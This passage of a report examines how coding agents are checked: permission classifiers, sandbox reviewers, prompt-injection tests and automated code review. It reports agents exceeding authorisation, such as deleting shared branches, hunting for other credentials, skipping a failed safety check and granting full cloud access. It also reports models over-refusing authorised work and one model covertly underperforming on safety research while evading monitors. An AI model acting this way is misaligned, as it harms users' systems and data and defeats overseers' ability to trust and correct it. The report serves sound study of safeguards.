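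Even with these error rates, most blocks could be needless. If ten of 10,000 actions were dangerous, auto mode would stop about eight of them, along with 40 harmless ones. That may be acceptable, since a needless block usually leads only to a retry. But people who see mostly needless blocks may learn to distrust the necessary ones too.

Anthropic later compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using a model to grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. But users had chosen their own mode, and Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems. If people followed that advice, the manual sessions would have involved more dangerous work to begin with.

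### Dangerous actions and mistaken consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (pull request) has not agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the history of a branch on the server. Similarly, a user who approved one risky action has not necessarily approved the next one like it. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no version that fixed this without drawbacks that outweighed the benefit.

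Anthropic's internal incident log shows why the distinction is difficult. Besides deleting the shared branches mentioned earlier, agents copied an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal computing cluster and tried to alter the structure of a live database. Each time, the agent was trying to do its job. The following cases include examples that Anthropic adapted from the log and, in the last two rows, actions that auto mode blocked at the company:

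| What the person wanted | What the agent tried | What the person had not agreed to |
|---|---|---|
| "Clean up old branches" | Delete every matching branch on the server | Deleting anything beyond her own machine |
| "Cancel my job" | Cancel the job with the most similar name | Cancelling what might be a colleague's job |
| A task that needed a login | Search the machine for other access tokens after its own failed | Using credentials meant for other work |
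| Help with a faulty script | Post the script on an outside sharing site | Showing the code to outsiders |
| A new version deployed | Skip the safety check that had just failed | Releasing without the check |
| A report uploaded to an internal drive | Publish it on a public site when the upload failed | Making the report public |
| Read-only access to billing data | Grant full control of the cloud account | Any power to change things |

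Many of these commands would be fine in another session. Cancelling a job is harmless if the job belongs to the person who asked, and developers delete old branches all the time. A list of forbidden commands would therefore either block ordinary work or miss these cases.

Auto mode now applies a stricter rule to consent given in conversation. To clear a block, the user must name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. For example, "you can force-push" is not enough, but naming the branch as well may be. The approval covers one action unless the user says it is a standing approval, and some kinds of action stay blocked even with approval. Users can also set limits in conversation. If a developer says "don't push", the classifier should block pushes until she lifts the restriction. Anthropic recommends a permanent deny rule when the limit must hold, because Claude Code may drop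 the original message when it summarises a long conversation.

### Auto-review at the edge of the sandbox

OpenAI released Auto-review in April 2026. When Codex asks to do something its sandbox doesn't allow, a separate Codex agent decides whether to approve the request, instead of a person. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this changes only who reviews the request and does not widen the sandbox. Users have to choose Auto-review, since OpenAI's documentation lists a person as the default reviewer.

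The reviewing agent gets more information than Anthropic's classifier. It receives a shortened record of the session, including the user's messages, the coding agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their output, but not the coding agent's private reasoning. It can also run read-only checks, although it rarely does. OpenAI keeps the two agents separate because an agent under pressure to finish a task may treat an approval request as another obstacle.

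In the snapshot that Trębacz and colleagues describe, the reviewer approved 713 of the 720 requests and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Three interruptions instead of 720 is a 240-fold reduction, in line with OpenAI's general figure of about 200. The 720 requests don't include the 9,280 questions that the sandbox had already made unnecessary.

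An approval rate of about 99% is no more informative here than 93% was for people. It shows that the reviewer seldom gets in the way, not that it stops what it should. For that, OpenAI used mostly artificial cases, because dangerous actions are rare in its own traffic:

| Test | Dangerous cases refused |
|---|---|
| Overeager actions, such as unintended data transfers or irreversible operations | 90.3% |
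| Prompt injection, three main kinds of attack | 99.3% |
| Prompt injection, all kinds, including deletion and tampering | 90.2% |
| A hard set from MonitoringBench, counting a refusal anywhere in the run | 96.1% |

OpenAI does not give the number of cases in these tests. It says most of the additional misses across all kinds of prompt injection involved actions the reviewer rated as not serious enough to refuse, and that its researchers often agreed with those ratings. The 9.7% miss rate for overeager actions is lower than Anthropic's 17%, but one test used synthetic cases and the other used real ones, so the figures don't show which product is safer.

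Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security. Human testers and automated tools found cases in which it wrongly approved commands. It reviews only requests to leave the sandbox, and OpenAI does not present it as protection against a model that hides its aims.

### Different inputs and different defaults

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
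| What it reviews | Most actions other than reads and edits inside the project | Requests to cross the sandbox boundary |
| Does the reviewer see tool output? | No, with a few exceptions | Yes, in shortened form |
| When does it stop the agent? | After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session; Claude Code then asks the person | After 3 refusals in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews; Codex then ends the turn |
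| How can a user overrule it? | Approve the blocked action or state consent in conversation | Approve one retry, which the reviewer checks again |
| Is it the default? | Yes, for most interactive sessions | No |

Anthropic's documentation describes auto mode and the sandbox as separate protections that a user can combine. With auto mode alone, if the classifier misses a risky command, that command runs with whatever access the agent has. Codex's reviewer makes fewer decisions, but each action it approves runs outside the sandbox.

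Anthropic commissioned a test in which a company called Trajectory Labs attacked both products with 72 prompt-injection scenarios, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. With permission checks switched off, attacks on the Claude models still succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so auto mode's classifier had almost nothing to catch. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 19.03% without Auto-review, so OpenAI's reviewer prevented more than two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The test is better evidence about the coding models than about the reviewers. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review soon after the test.

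### When nobody has stated the limits

In an independent study, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) got far worse results with deliberately vague requests. They gave Claude Code 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and cleaning up branches, without fully stating which jobs or branches it could touch. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went beyond what was permitted. It did not send some kinds of action to the classifier, and these made up more than a third of all actions that changed something. Among the actions it did review, the classifier missed 70% of the unauthorized ones and blocked 32% of the permitted ones. Ji and colleagues say this doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the study's tasks were so different from ordinary use.

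Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, reused these tasks with newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and with a third agent, Qwen Code. In one task, the user asks the agent to remove old experiment files for a range of tickets. Under the answer key, the agent may delete only the user's own files, but the user doesn't mention this limit. The agent proposed deleting someone else's files, and the checker approved.

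For 132 of the 143 actions that went too far, the rule that made them wrong appeared neither in the request nor in any tool output. The checkers had no way to know it. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating the limits, such as whose files the agent could delete, and submitted the same actions again:

| Checker | Excessive actions approved: original request | With limits stated | Permitted actions blocked: original request | With limits stated |
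|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The percentages for Claude Code are based on only 24 excessive actions, and its checker was inconsistent, approving 13, 10 and 16 of them in three passes with the same original requests. Still, the improvement was large for all three products. Stronger checking models did not bring a similar improvement. Codex's checker approved 77 of 84 excessive actions with its usual model and 82 with a stronger one.

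Some of Codex's remaining errors are the reverse of those that Anthropic found in its own classifier, which detected the danger but wrongly inferred the user's consent. When the limits were stated, Codex's reviewer usually identified that the user had not authorised an excessive action. Yet it approved 16 of the 30 excessive actions that it rated as medium risk, mostly because the damage seemed small or reversible.

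The experiment also compared checkers with and without tool output, which Anthropic withholds from its classifier. Nine models acted as checkers under a common procedure. Without tool output, they approved 60% of job cancellations that exceeded clear limits, because a command that cancels a job may contain only the job's number. With the output, which could show who owned the job, they approved 4%. Anthropic knowingly accepts more of these errors to protect its classifier from hostile text.

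A model that checks actions can be too permissive when a rule is missing, but it may also be too cautious when the evidence is complete. *SteerBench-Work (2026)* tested approval decisions by models from several companies and counted 471 refusals of authorised work against 15 approvals of unsafe actions. The models did worst when the evidence had already ruled out a familiar risk.

Stating the limits helped the coding agents even more than the checkers. Yang and colleagues had the three agents redo all 128 tasks with the added sentences, and in 384 runs none proposed an action that went too far. But those sentences were complete and correct because they came from the answer key. The developer in the shop would have to think of the limits herself, for example that the agent may rebuild the test database on her machine only if no colleague is using it.

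Auto mode encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, so Claude may not ask about a limit that the user forgot to state. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that a person review Claude's actions.

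## Checking finished changes: automated reviewers and human maintainers

The reviewer of a finished change has to decide whether it works, whether it is what the team wanted, and whether the project should maintain it. Suppose the shop's agent opens a pull request for the free-shipping fix. The fix works if an order of exactly €50 ships free and nothing else has broken. It is what the team wanted if it also handles orders with coupons as intended. The team may still reject it if it adds another copy of the fee function, because someone would have to update that copy whenever the rule changes.

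Tests are best at showing whether a change works, because a program can run the software and compare the output with the expected result. They can show that the change is what the team wanted only if someone has written a test for it, and they show little about whether the code is worth keeping. Tests can also accept bad code and reject good code. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports that SWE-ABS, a stricter set of tests for SWE-bench Verified, rejects 18.6% of the patches that passed the original tests. Tests taken from a pull request can reject good code because, as OpenAI points out, developers wrote them to check one specific change and not every valid solution. Teams therefore also have a person or a model read the change.

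### OpenAI's code reviewer

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained two of its coding models, GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, to review code as a separate task from writing it. The resulting reviewer checks every pull request inside OpenAI, and engineers can also run it before they share a change. By October 2025 it was also reviewing more than 100,000 pull requests a day outside the company.

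Automated checks also grade a model's code during training, but OpenAI did not simply reuse those checks. A false alarm in training costs little, so the checks can be oversensitive, and they can use extra information about the task. A reviewer of real pull requests often has no complete specification, and a person has to deal with each false alarm. OpenAI therefore favoured precision (the share of comments that are correct) over recall (the share of real faults that the reviewer finds), on the grounds that developers will stop using a noisy reviewer. It wanted comments with a high expected value:

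value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking the comment − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose an uncaught bug wastes an hour, checking a comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm loses another 10 minutes through wasted work and lost trust. A comment with a 50% chance of being correct saves 30 − 5 − 5 = 20 minutes on average. At 20%, the result is 12 − 5 − 8 = −1 minute, so the reviewer should leave the comment out. A remark about a typo that saves 2 minutes isn't worth making even if it is certain to be correct, because checking it takes 5. Teams can shift this balance with instructions in AGENTS.md.

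Most earlier automated reviewers received only the diff and sometimes a few surrounding lines. This is fast, but it hides how the change interacts with the rest of the program. For example, a corrected fee function looks complete in the diff, but a reviewer who opens the basket page will find that the page calculates its own estimate of the fee. When OpenAI gave GPT-5 the whole repository and let it run code, the model caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training it specifically for review improved the results further.

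Authors at OpenAI changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex in the cloud, and 46% of those comments led to a change, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. These rates don't prove that the comments were correct, since an author using Codex may find it quicker to make the change than to argue.

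Trębacz and colleagues take the similar rates as a sign that the reviewer remains effective on code from the model it is based on. But faults that both the writer and the reviewer missed would not show up in these rates. In a separate test with known faults, the reviewer found more in human-written code than in Codex's. When the researchers gave the reviewer less computation, its results also worsened faster on Codex's code.

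### How many faults reviewers find

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) provides a more independent measure. It uses 1,000 tasks from 98 open-source repositories, based on bugs that people had confirmed and fixed, each traced to the pull request that introduced it. In half of the tasks, a human reviewer had caught the bug before the merge, and in the other half somebody had reported it afterwards. Agents reviewed each pull request without being told that it contained a bug, and got credit if the bug was among their five most serious findings.

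The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs. Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, found 47.7%. Opus 5 did better on bugs that people had caught before the merge (79.6%) than on those they had found only later (64.2%). The test does not penalise false alarms, so an agent that made four wrong comments and one right one could still get full credit.

Agents did much worse on 800 further tasks from one large company's private code, where more of the bugs depended on knowledge outside the diff. They also did worse on large changes. They mostly read code and seldom ran it; Opus 5 ran code in only 9.7% of its steps. Some agents accepted misleading pull request descriptions or code comments.

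Wrong patches that already pass the tests are harder to catch. Shen and colleagues had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 agent-written patches to Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 had passed the ordinary SWE-bench tests, but the researchers classed 55 as wrong and 35 as correct after applying the stricter tests and rechecking every label. The models could run code and write their own tests. Each model reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work it does before answering.

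| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted at low effort | Wrong patches accepted at high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

The models accepted wrong patches more often than they rejected correct ones, which happened in only 27 of 315 reviews. Even a reviewer this weak may be worth its cost, which averaged about nine cents per review for Opus. By the stricter tests, about 17 of every 100 Django patches that pass the ordinary tests are wrong, and Opus at high effort would reduce that to about eight.

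Some of the leniency may have been reasonable. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the issue the agent had to fix may not require what the stricter test checks, so a reviewer may be right to accept the patch even though it fails that test. Without those 32 patches, the benefit of higher effort was no longer statistically supported for any model. Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, which makes a tool that runs this kind of review, although the results do little to promote it.

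With smaller programs, models have made the opposite mistake of rejecting correct code. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites a test in which twelve models reviewed pairs of correct and buggy modules in Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the buggy modules, but they rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) also found that models often judge that correct code fails its requirements. So a reviewer that does well on small programs with known bugs may still miss an omission in a large framework.

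Better evidence can make even a weak reviewer reliable. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave six reviewing models the results of the official tests. On 122 new cases, five of the six caught more faulty patches and rejected fewer good ones, and two made no mistakes. Larger reviewers weren't consistently better. When the researchers gave reviewers organised but unchecked evidence, they caught more faults but also rejected more good patches. The researchers had used test outcomes to label the patches, so the test results nearly revealed the correct answers. Reviewers in ordinary work don't have official tests.

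### Comments that developers accept

A review comment that catches a bug helps only if the change's author acts on it. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects, up to November 2025. Reviewers on GitHub can suggest replacement code that the change's author can add with a click. Authors adopted 56.5% of the suggestions from people and 16.6% of those from AI agents.

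Agents and people each produced about 14,500 adopted suggestions, but agents made 88,011 in total and people made 25,673. Developers therefore had about 73,000 unadopted suggestions from agents to read or ignore. For defects alone, agents made 33,019 suggestions and people made 616, which at the reported adoption rates gives roughly 5,500 accepted repairs from agents and 330 from people. This isn't evidence that people find few defects, because they may describe most of them in words and leave the repair to the author.

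Adoption also depends on who makes the suggestion, since an author has good reason to accept one from the maintainer who decides whether to merge the change. The adopted AI suggestions increased the size and complexity of the code more than the adopted human ones did, so even accepted comments can add to the clean-up work. OpenAI's figure of 52.7% is not directly comparable with the 16.6% from Zhong and colleagues, because OpenAI counted any code change made in response to a comment, while Zhong and colleagues required the new code to resemble the suggestion.

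Agents also tend to report somewhat different bugs from the ones maintainers fix. In *PROBE* (2026), ten models searched repositories for bugs, and the best setup found only 20.8% of the bugs that maintainers had fixed. The other bugs that agents reported were generally real, but they were more often local errors, such as wrong arithmetic or a wrong comparison. Fixing them may be worthwhile, but a team that relied on agents to find its bugs would miss most of the bugs its maintainers would fix.

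### What maintainers would merge

METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, directly compared test results with maintainers' judgments. Four active maintainers of the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Of these patches, 265 had passed the SWE-bench tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and they were not told who wrote each patch.

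The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches. METR therefore treated 68% as a perfect score, so a model whose patches they accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. Even with this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the agent patches that passed the tests. Some rejected patches were verbose or broke the project's conventions. Others failed to fix the problem or broke something else, despite passing the tests.

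METR helped the agents by removing stray debugging files before the review and telling the maintainers to ignore missing tests. But each agent had only one attempt, while a human contributor usually revises a patch after the first review. METR doesn't conclude that agents can't produce mergeable work, and it suggests that better instructions could solve many of the problems. All five models are now more than a year old, so the share may well be higher today.

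When METR's maintainers reviewed the human patches again, they approved only 68% of them, even though the projects had already merged them. They rated most of the rejected patches as nearly ready, so the disagreement was largely about finishing touches. Whether a project should accept a change is partly a matter of taste, so no automated grader can match every maintainer.

### How FrontierCode stands in for a maintainer

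Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, tried to turn maintainers' judgement into a test that a computer can repeat. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, which had 150 tasks. More than 20 open-source developers built the tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each. The developers wrote in advance what they would look for in a solution, and the grading system applies those criteria to each model's work.

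| What the maintainer wants to know | How FrontierCode checks it |
|---|---|
| Does the change work? | It runs tests, and on complex tasks a model first adapts them to the names and structure the agent chose |
| Does the rest of the project still work? | It runs the project's own build, linter and other commands |
| Are the agent's new tests useful? | It runs them on the original code, where they must fail |
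| Does the change stay within the task? | It limits which files and how many lines the agent may change |
| Does the code fit the project? | A model compares the change with criteria that the maintainer wrote |

Some criteria are blockers, meaning the maintainer would refuse to merge a change that failed them. A solution that fails any blocker gets zero. Otherwise its score depends on how many criteria it meets, with some counting more than others. A model could therefore score 48% by clearing the blockers on 60% of the tasks and averaging 80% on those, so the score isn't the percentage of patches that maintainers would merge.

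One task shows what such criteria add to tests. The agent had to write a function for printing warnings in a C++ program and use it throughout. For warnings that ran over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 printed the first line with the new function and sent the rest directly to the error output, which the maintainer had made a blocker. The user would see the same text, but if the team later changed the function to send warnings somewhere else, only the first line would move.

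The task authors looked for weak criteria by trying to pass with deliberately bad solutions and by writing valid solutions of a different kind to check that the grader accepted them.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released on 27 October, has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. It puts more weight on thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that an agent should infer without being told. For example, if a user reports a bug that also exists in similar code, the agent should fix it in both places. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest at launch, with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in Anthropic's comparison in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

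These scores can't be compared directly with METR's because FrontierCode's tasks are larger and deliberately hard. Each set of criteria also reflects the judgement of the maintainer who wrote it, and METR's results suggest that another maintainer might set a different standard. Cognition said at launch that it did not plan to publish the tasks, which keeps them out of training data but prevents outsiders from checking the criteria. As in METR's study, the test grades finished work, so a maintainer can't ask for a small correction before merging.

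### Agents that review their own code

Many organisations let coding agents check their own work. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, ran the survey, and CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored it. Of the respondents, 47% said their organisations relied on agents to review code those agents had written. But 82% said developers still manually reviewed most or all AI-generated code before merging it, so self-review usually seems to be an extra check.

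The pattern also appears in public projects. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that, of the agent-written pull requests with a recorded review, 57.6% were reviewed only by agents, 8.1% only by people, and the rest by both. Some maintainers may have read changes without commenting. Zhong and colleagues found only 928 conversations in which an agent reviewed agent-written code, and in 94% of them the reviewing agent had also written the code.

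An agent can review its code in the conversation where it wrote the code, or a new session of the same model can review it without that history. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), models wrote patches for GitHub issues and then rated whether the patches were correct. When patches appeared in a new conversation, as something the user had supplied, a model given one correct and one incorrect patch would rate the correct one higher 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the model rated the patch in its next turn and 89% when it did so in the same reply, mainly because it gave its incorrect patches higher ratings.

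In another of their experiments, hidden instructions in the repository had led the model to write insecure code. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such code in the conversation where it had written it. Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect, and the bias was much weaker or absent for code from other models or people. A company that tests its reviewer only on other people's code could therefore overestimate how well the reviewer checks code it wrote itself.

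It is less clear whether a model in a new session still misses its own errors more often than another model would. In Reddy, Lolla and Sanku (2026), *Articulate but Wrong*, eleven models, most of them older, converted short programs from Python 2 to Python 3. Dividing 5 by 2 gives 2 in Python 2 but 2.5 in Python 3, so a conversion can change a program's result without causing an error. Each model then judged its own conversions in a separate request, without being told whose they were.

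The models approved 83 of the 262 conversions that had changed the program's behaviour in this part of the test. Six models caught all their own errors, and one caught none. In one case, that model correctly explained that the two versions of Python divide differently, then concluded that the result would stay the same because the code used the same division sign. Reddy and colleagues did not have the models judge one another's work, but different models tended to fail on the same programs, so a second model may share the first one's misunderstanding.

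*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared reviewers on 30 short pieces (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) written by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. A new Claude session and GPT-5.4 did about equally well overall but found partly different errors. Together, one review from each found 85 of the 150 errors, while two Claude reviews found 64. However, two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a stronger reviewer, not from using two different models.

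The scoring may also have favoured GPT-5.4. It matched words in the reviews against Korean descriptions of the errors, and 20 of the 30 Claude reviews in the main comparison were in English. Since the errors were planted, the experiment doesn't show how well Claude detects mistakes that it made in its own code without noticing.

So there is good evidence for starting a new session before an agent reviews its own work, but only weak evidence that the reviewer has to be a different model. Even a different model may make the same mistake as the agent that wrote the code. If the shop has never stated its coupon policy, both may assume the same wrong rule.

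Code review may also fail to show that an agent could have done better. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had silently underperformed on some safety research and that the company's monitors had mostly missed it.

### The case for human review and the reply

People learn about a project by reviewing changes to it. Osmani (2026) notes in *Agentic Code Review* that teams used to learn how their software fitted together by reading one another's code. The conversations that Zhong and colleagues analysed support this. When people reviewed human-written code, 31% of their opening comments were questions asked to understand it, such as why the author was removing something. On both human-written and agent-written code, 4–6% of people's comments passed on knowledge about the project. By contrast, more than 95% of the AI agents'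 comments reported defects or proposed improvements.

When people reviewed agent-written code, only 17% of their opening comments were such questions. Reviewers may learn less from an agent's changes, or expect less from its answers. Lopopolo's team at OpenAI, which left most of its reviewing to agents, needed a daily meeting to keep up with its own code.

The other argument for human review is responsibility. LeadDev asked who is accountable if one agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. The most common answer, at 48%, was the person who requested the change, while 14% named the person who approved it. Someone who has never looked at the code can accept the blame for it, but can't easily judge beforehand whether the risk is acceptable.

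These arguments assume that people read the code properly, and they often don't. In the LeadDev survey, 58% said they understood the intent of AI-generated changes but not every detail, and 11% mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests. Osmani cites data from the software company Faros AI in which the number of pull requests merged without any review rose by 31.3% as teams used AI more. Faros and CodeRabbit both sell products in this market, so they benefit if people believe human review is failing.

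Bugs in merged code are better evidence that people miss faults. Yang and colleagues collected 500 bugs that went unnoticed until after the merge, and Claude Opus 5 found 64.2% of them from the original pull requests. The researchers chose how many of these bugs to include, so their results can't show what share of all bugs people miss. Cognition also found subtle faults in accepted code while preparing its benchmark, including a security vulnerability that an agent discovered in merged code.

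Adding an automated review to a human one doesn't necessarily combine their strengths. In an experiment that Yang and colleagues cite, experienced developers who received reviews written by a model found more low-severity problems but didn't find more high-severity ones or save time. The model's comments drew their attention to the parts of the code it mentioned. OpenAI also warns that teams may treat a review without comments as a guarantee that the code is safe.

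Some teams now save human review for the changes where a mistake would do the most harm. Harjot Gill, CodeRabbit's chief executive, told Kerner that most of the company's low-risk changes go out without human review. Gill thinks changes to payments, access rights or databases should go to an engineer responsible for that part of the software. This depends on recognising the risky changes, and 68% of those surveyed said reviewers in their organisations don't consistently know which ones need a closer look. The shop's free-shipping fix affects what customers pay, but it would be easy to class as low-risk because it changes only a single comparison.

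## Human effort at software firms and AI laboratories

A company can give all its developers a coding agent within weeks, but it can't add reviewers who know its code that quickly. In the LeadDev survey reported by Kerner, half of the respondents said developers each opened at least 25% more pull requests since adopting AI coding tools. Review capacity was the biggest bottleneck in software delivery for 45%, and only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Boonstra (2026), an engineer in Google's Office of the CTO, describes the same shift in one team, where reviewing and integrating code became the slow part of shipping software.

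Work records show more than opinions do about what happens across a whole firm. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, obtained such records from Jellyfish, whose software tracks the activity of engineering teams. The paper's 14 November version, which Woodruff (2026) summarises in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, covers 445 million events from 720,542 engineers at 655 firms between January 2021 and August 2026. The records link code on GitHub with calendars, staff data, AI tool use, and tasks in Jira, a program for listing and tracking work.

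### Comparing early and late adopters

Firms adopted agents at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare firms that already had them with firms that did not. Suppose firm A adopts agents in March and firm B in September. Between winter and summer, A's weekly pull requests rise from 100 to 150 and B's from 100 to 110. A's would probably have risen by 10 anyway, as B's did, so the estimated effect of agents is the other 40. Economists call this a staggered difference-in-differences design. He et al. used a similar comparison for projects that adopted Cursor, but they studied code in public repositories, whereas Chen and Stratton could also see whether a firm finished more work.

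The method assumes that A and B would have grown similarly if neither had adopted agents. Chen and Stratton defend this assumption by describing how companies buy software. A firm has to gather information, get security and legal approval, and run a small pilot. The time these steps take varies for reasons that plausibly have little to do with the firm's growth.

### More code than finished work

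| Measure | Change after a firm adopts agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Resolved Jira issues | +13.7% |
| Time from opening a pull request to approval | +56.1% |
| Wait until a reviewer starts | +59.9% |
| Time in active review | +58.5% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Labour spent on coding | −22.7% |
| Labour spent on review | +43.4% |

A Jira issue counts as resolved once its code is in use, so resolved issues measure finished work better than pull requests do. Resolved issues rose less than a third as much as lines of code, and Chen and Stratton describe the rise as borderline. The older AI assistants had essentially no effect on resolved issues.

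The November figure is also above the upper limit in the August version of the paper. That version covered 718 firms up to March 2026. It found 30% more lines of code but no significant change in resolved issues, and it ruled out an increase in resolved issues of more than 12%. Agents may have become more useful in the months that the newer version adds, but the set of firms also changed.

Agents might also have led teams to take on bigger issues, in which case simply counting issues would understate the gain. For the August version, Chen and Stratton trained a model to predict how long each issue would take an engineer, and found no change in the average predicted time.

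The labour estimates show people spending less time writing code and more time reviewing it. At these percentages, a team that used to spend 100 hours a week coding and 40 reviewing would spend about 77 coding and 57 reviewing, so the extra reviewing would take up 17 of the 23 hours saved on coding. The August version found no significant effect on employment at the firms. Its estimates rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total employment, but for engineers they rule out only a fall of more than 13.8%.

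### Too many changes or weaker drafts

Review could have slowed because reviewers have more pull requests to read or because each one needs more correction. Volume alone can explain a longer wait. A junior engineer whom Chen and Stratton interviewed worked on a project where only one senior engineer could approve changes, and that engineer looked at the junior's work about once a week. If agents let the junior write twice as much, the senior would have no more time to review it.

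In the August version, requests for changes per pull request nearly doubled while the size of pull requests stayed about the same, so volume alone doesn't explain why reviewers write more comments on each change. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-generated article, takes this as evidence that weaker drafts are the main cause, and concludes that hiring reviewers or adding an AI reviewer may address the wrong problem.

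That conclusion is too strong, because the effects of the two causes multiply. If a team opens 100 pull requests a month and reviewers send back 20, each of which needs a second review, the total is 120 reviews.

| What changes | Pull requests | Sent back | Reviews needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| Only the volume, by 36% | 136 | 27 | 163 |
| Only the drafts, with twice the share sent back | 100 | 40 | 140 |
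| Both | 136 | 54 | 190 |

In this example, volume adds more reviews than weak drafts do. The starting share of 20% is invented, and weak drafts would matter more if it were higher. An AI reviewer can also improve drafts if the author runs it before asking a colleague for a review, as engineers at OpenAI can.

The increase in comments may have causes other than worse code. Reviewers may be stricter with changes they know an agent wrote, or ask more questions because the author can't explain the changes. Authors may use agents on parts of the program they don't know well. Some of the added comments could come from automated reviewers, which 79.1% of the firms have adopted, although people still do most of the reviewing and commenting.

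METR's maintainers didn't know who had written each patch, so stricter treatment of agents can't explain why they accepted fewer patches from agents than from people. But the human patches had already gone through review, so the result only modestly supports the explanation that agents write weaker drafts. Chen and Stratton don't choose between the two explanations. In their model of software production, agents increase the amount of code and also change its quality, and either effect can delay review.

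### Other changes at the same firms

Pipeline Mag suggests that firms may also have tightened their approval rules after outages. One engineer told Chen and Stratton that AI-generated commits had caused outages at the company, which then required a senior engineer to approve any AI-generated code. If agents caused the outages, the delay is still a consequence of adopting them. But the rule slows good changes as well as bad ones, so a longer wait at that company is weak evidence about the quality of the average draft.

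A firm might also adopt agents as part of a wider push for output, with new managers or new deadlines. The estimated effect of agents would then include the effects of the whole push. Varying procurement times make this less likely but don't rule it out. But the estimates probably understate the effect on heavy users, because Chen and Stratton date adoption by firm and average over everyone there, including engineers who never open the tool.

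The day before reading the paper, Woodruff had written that most teams faced with much more code approve it without proper review, and that their software then breaks more. He withdrew both claims. Review at these firms took longer and involved more comments, and bug reports per developer didn't change significantly. Woodruff now sees the review bottleneck as a safeguard that works under heavy load, with reviewers catching bad changes and sending them back.

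The records partly support this. Slower reviews with more comments are hard to reconcile with mass rubber-stamping. But faults that reviewers caught are only part of the gap between 35.7% more pull requests and 13.7% more resolved issues. The rest may include good work still waiting, or issues that now take several small pull requests instead of one. The average time to approval also leaves out changes that developers merge without approval, so those can't lower it. Woodruff adds that companies that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most, and that counting bug reports is very different from counting outages, on which the paper has no data.

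### The slowest step sets the pace

Other evidence also shows that gains in coding shrink before they reach users. O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck* cites data on 28 million runs from CircleCI, which provides automated testing for software teams. Activity on development branches had grown enormously, but the flow of changes into main versions was flat or falling. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found moderately more new apps in four large marketplaces but no increase in total use.

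Demirer and colleagues also estimated how well AI effort can replace human effort in producing software. Their elasticity of substitution is 0.25, where 0 would mean that the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. In the standard formula for such a process, and assuming that both inputs count equally, an elasticity of 0.25 gives:

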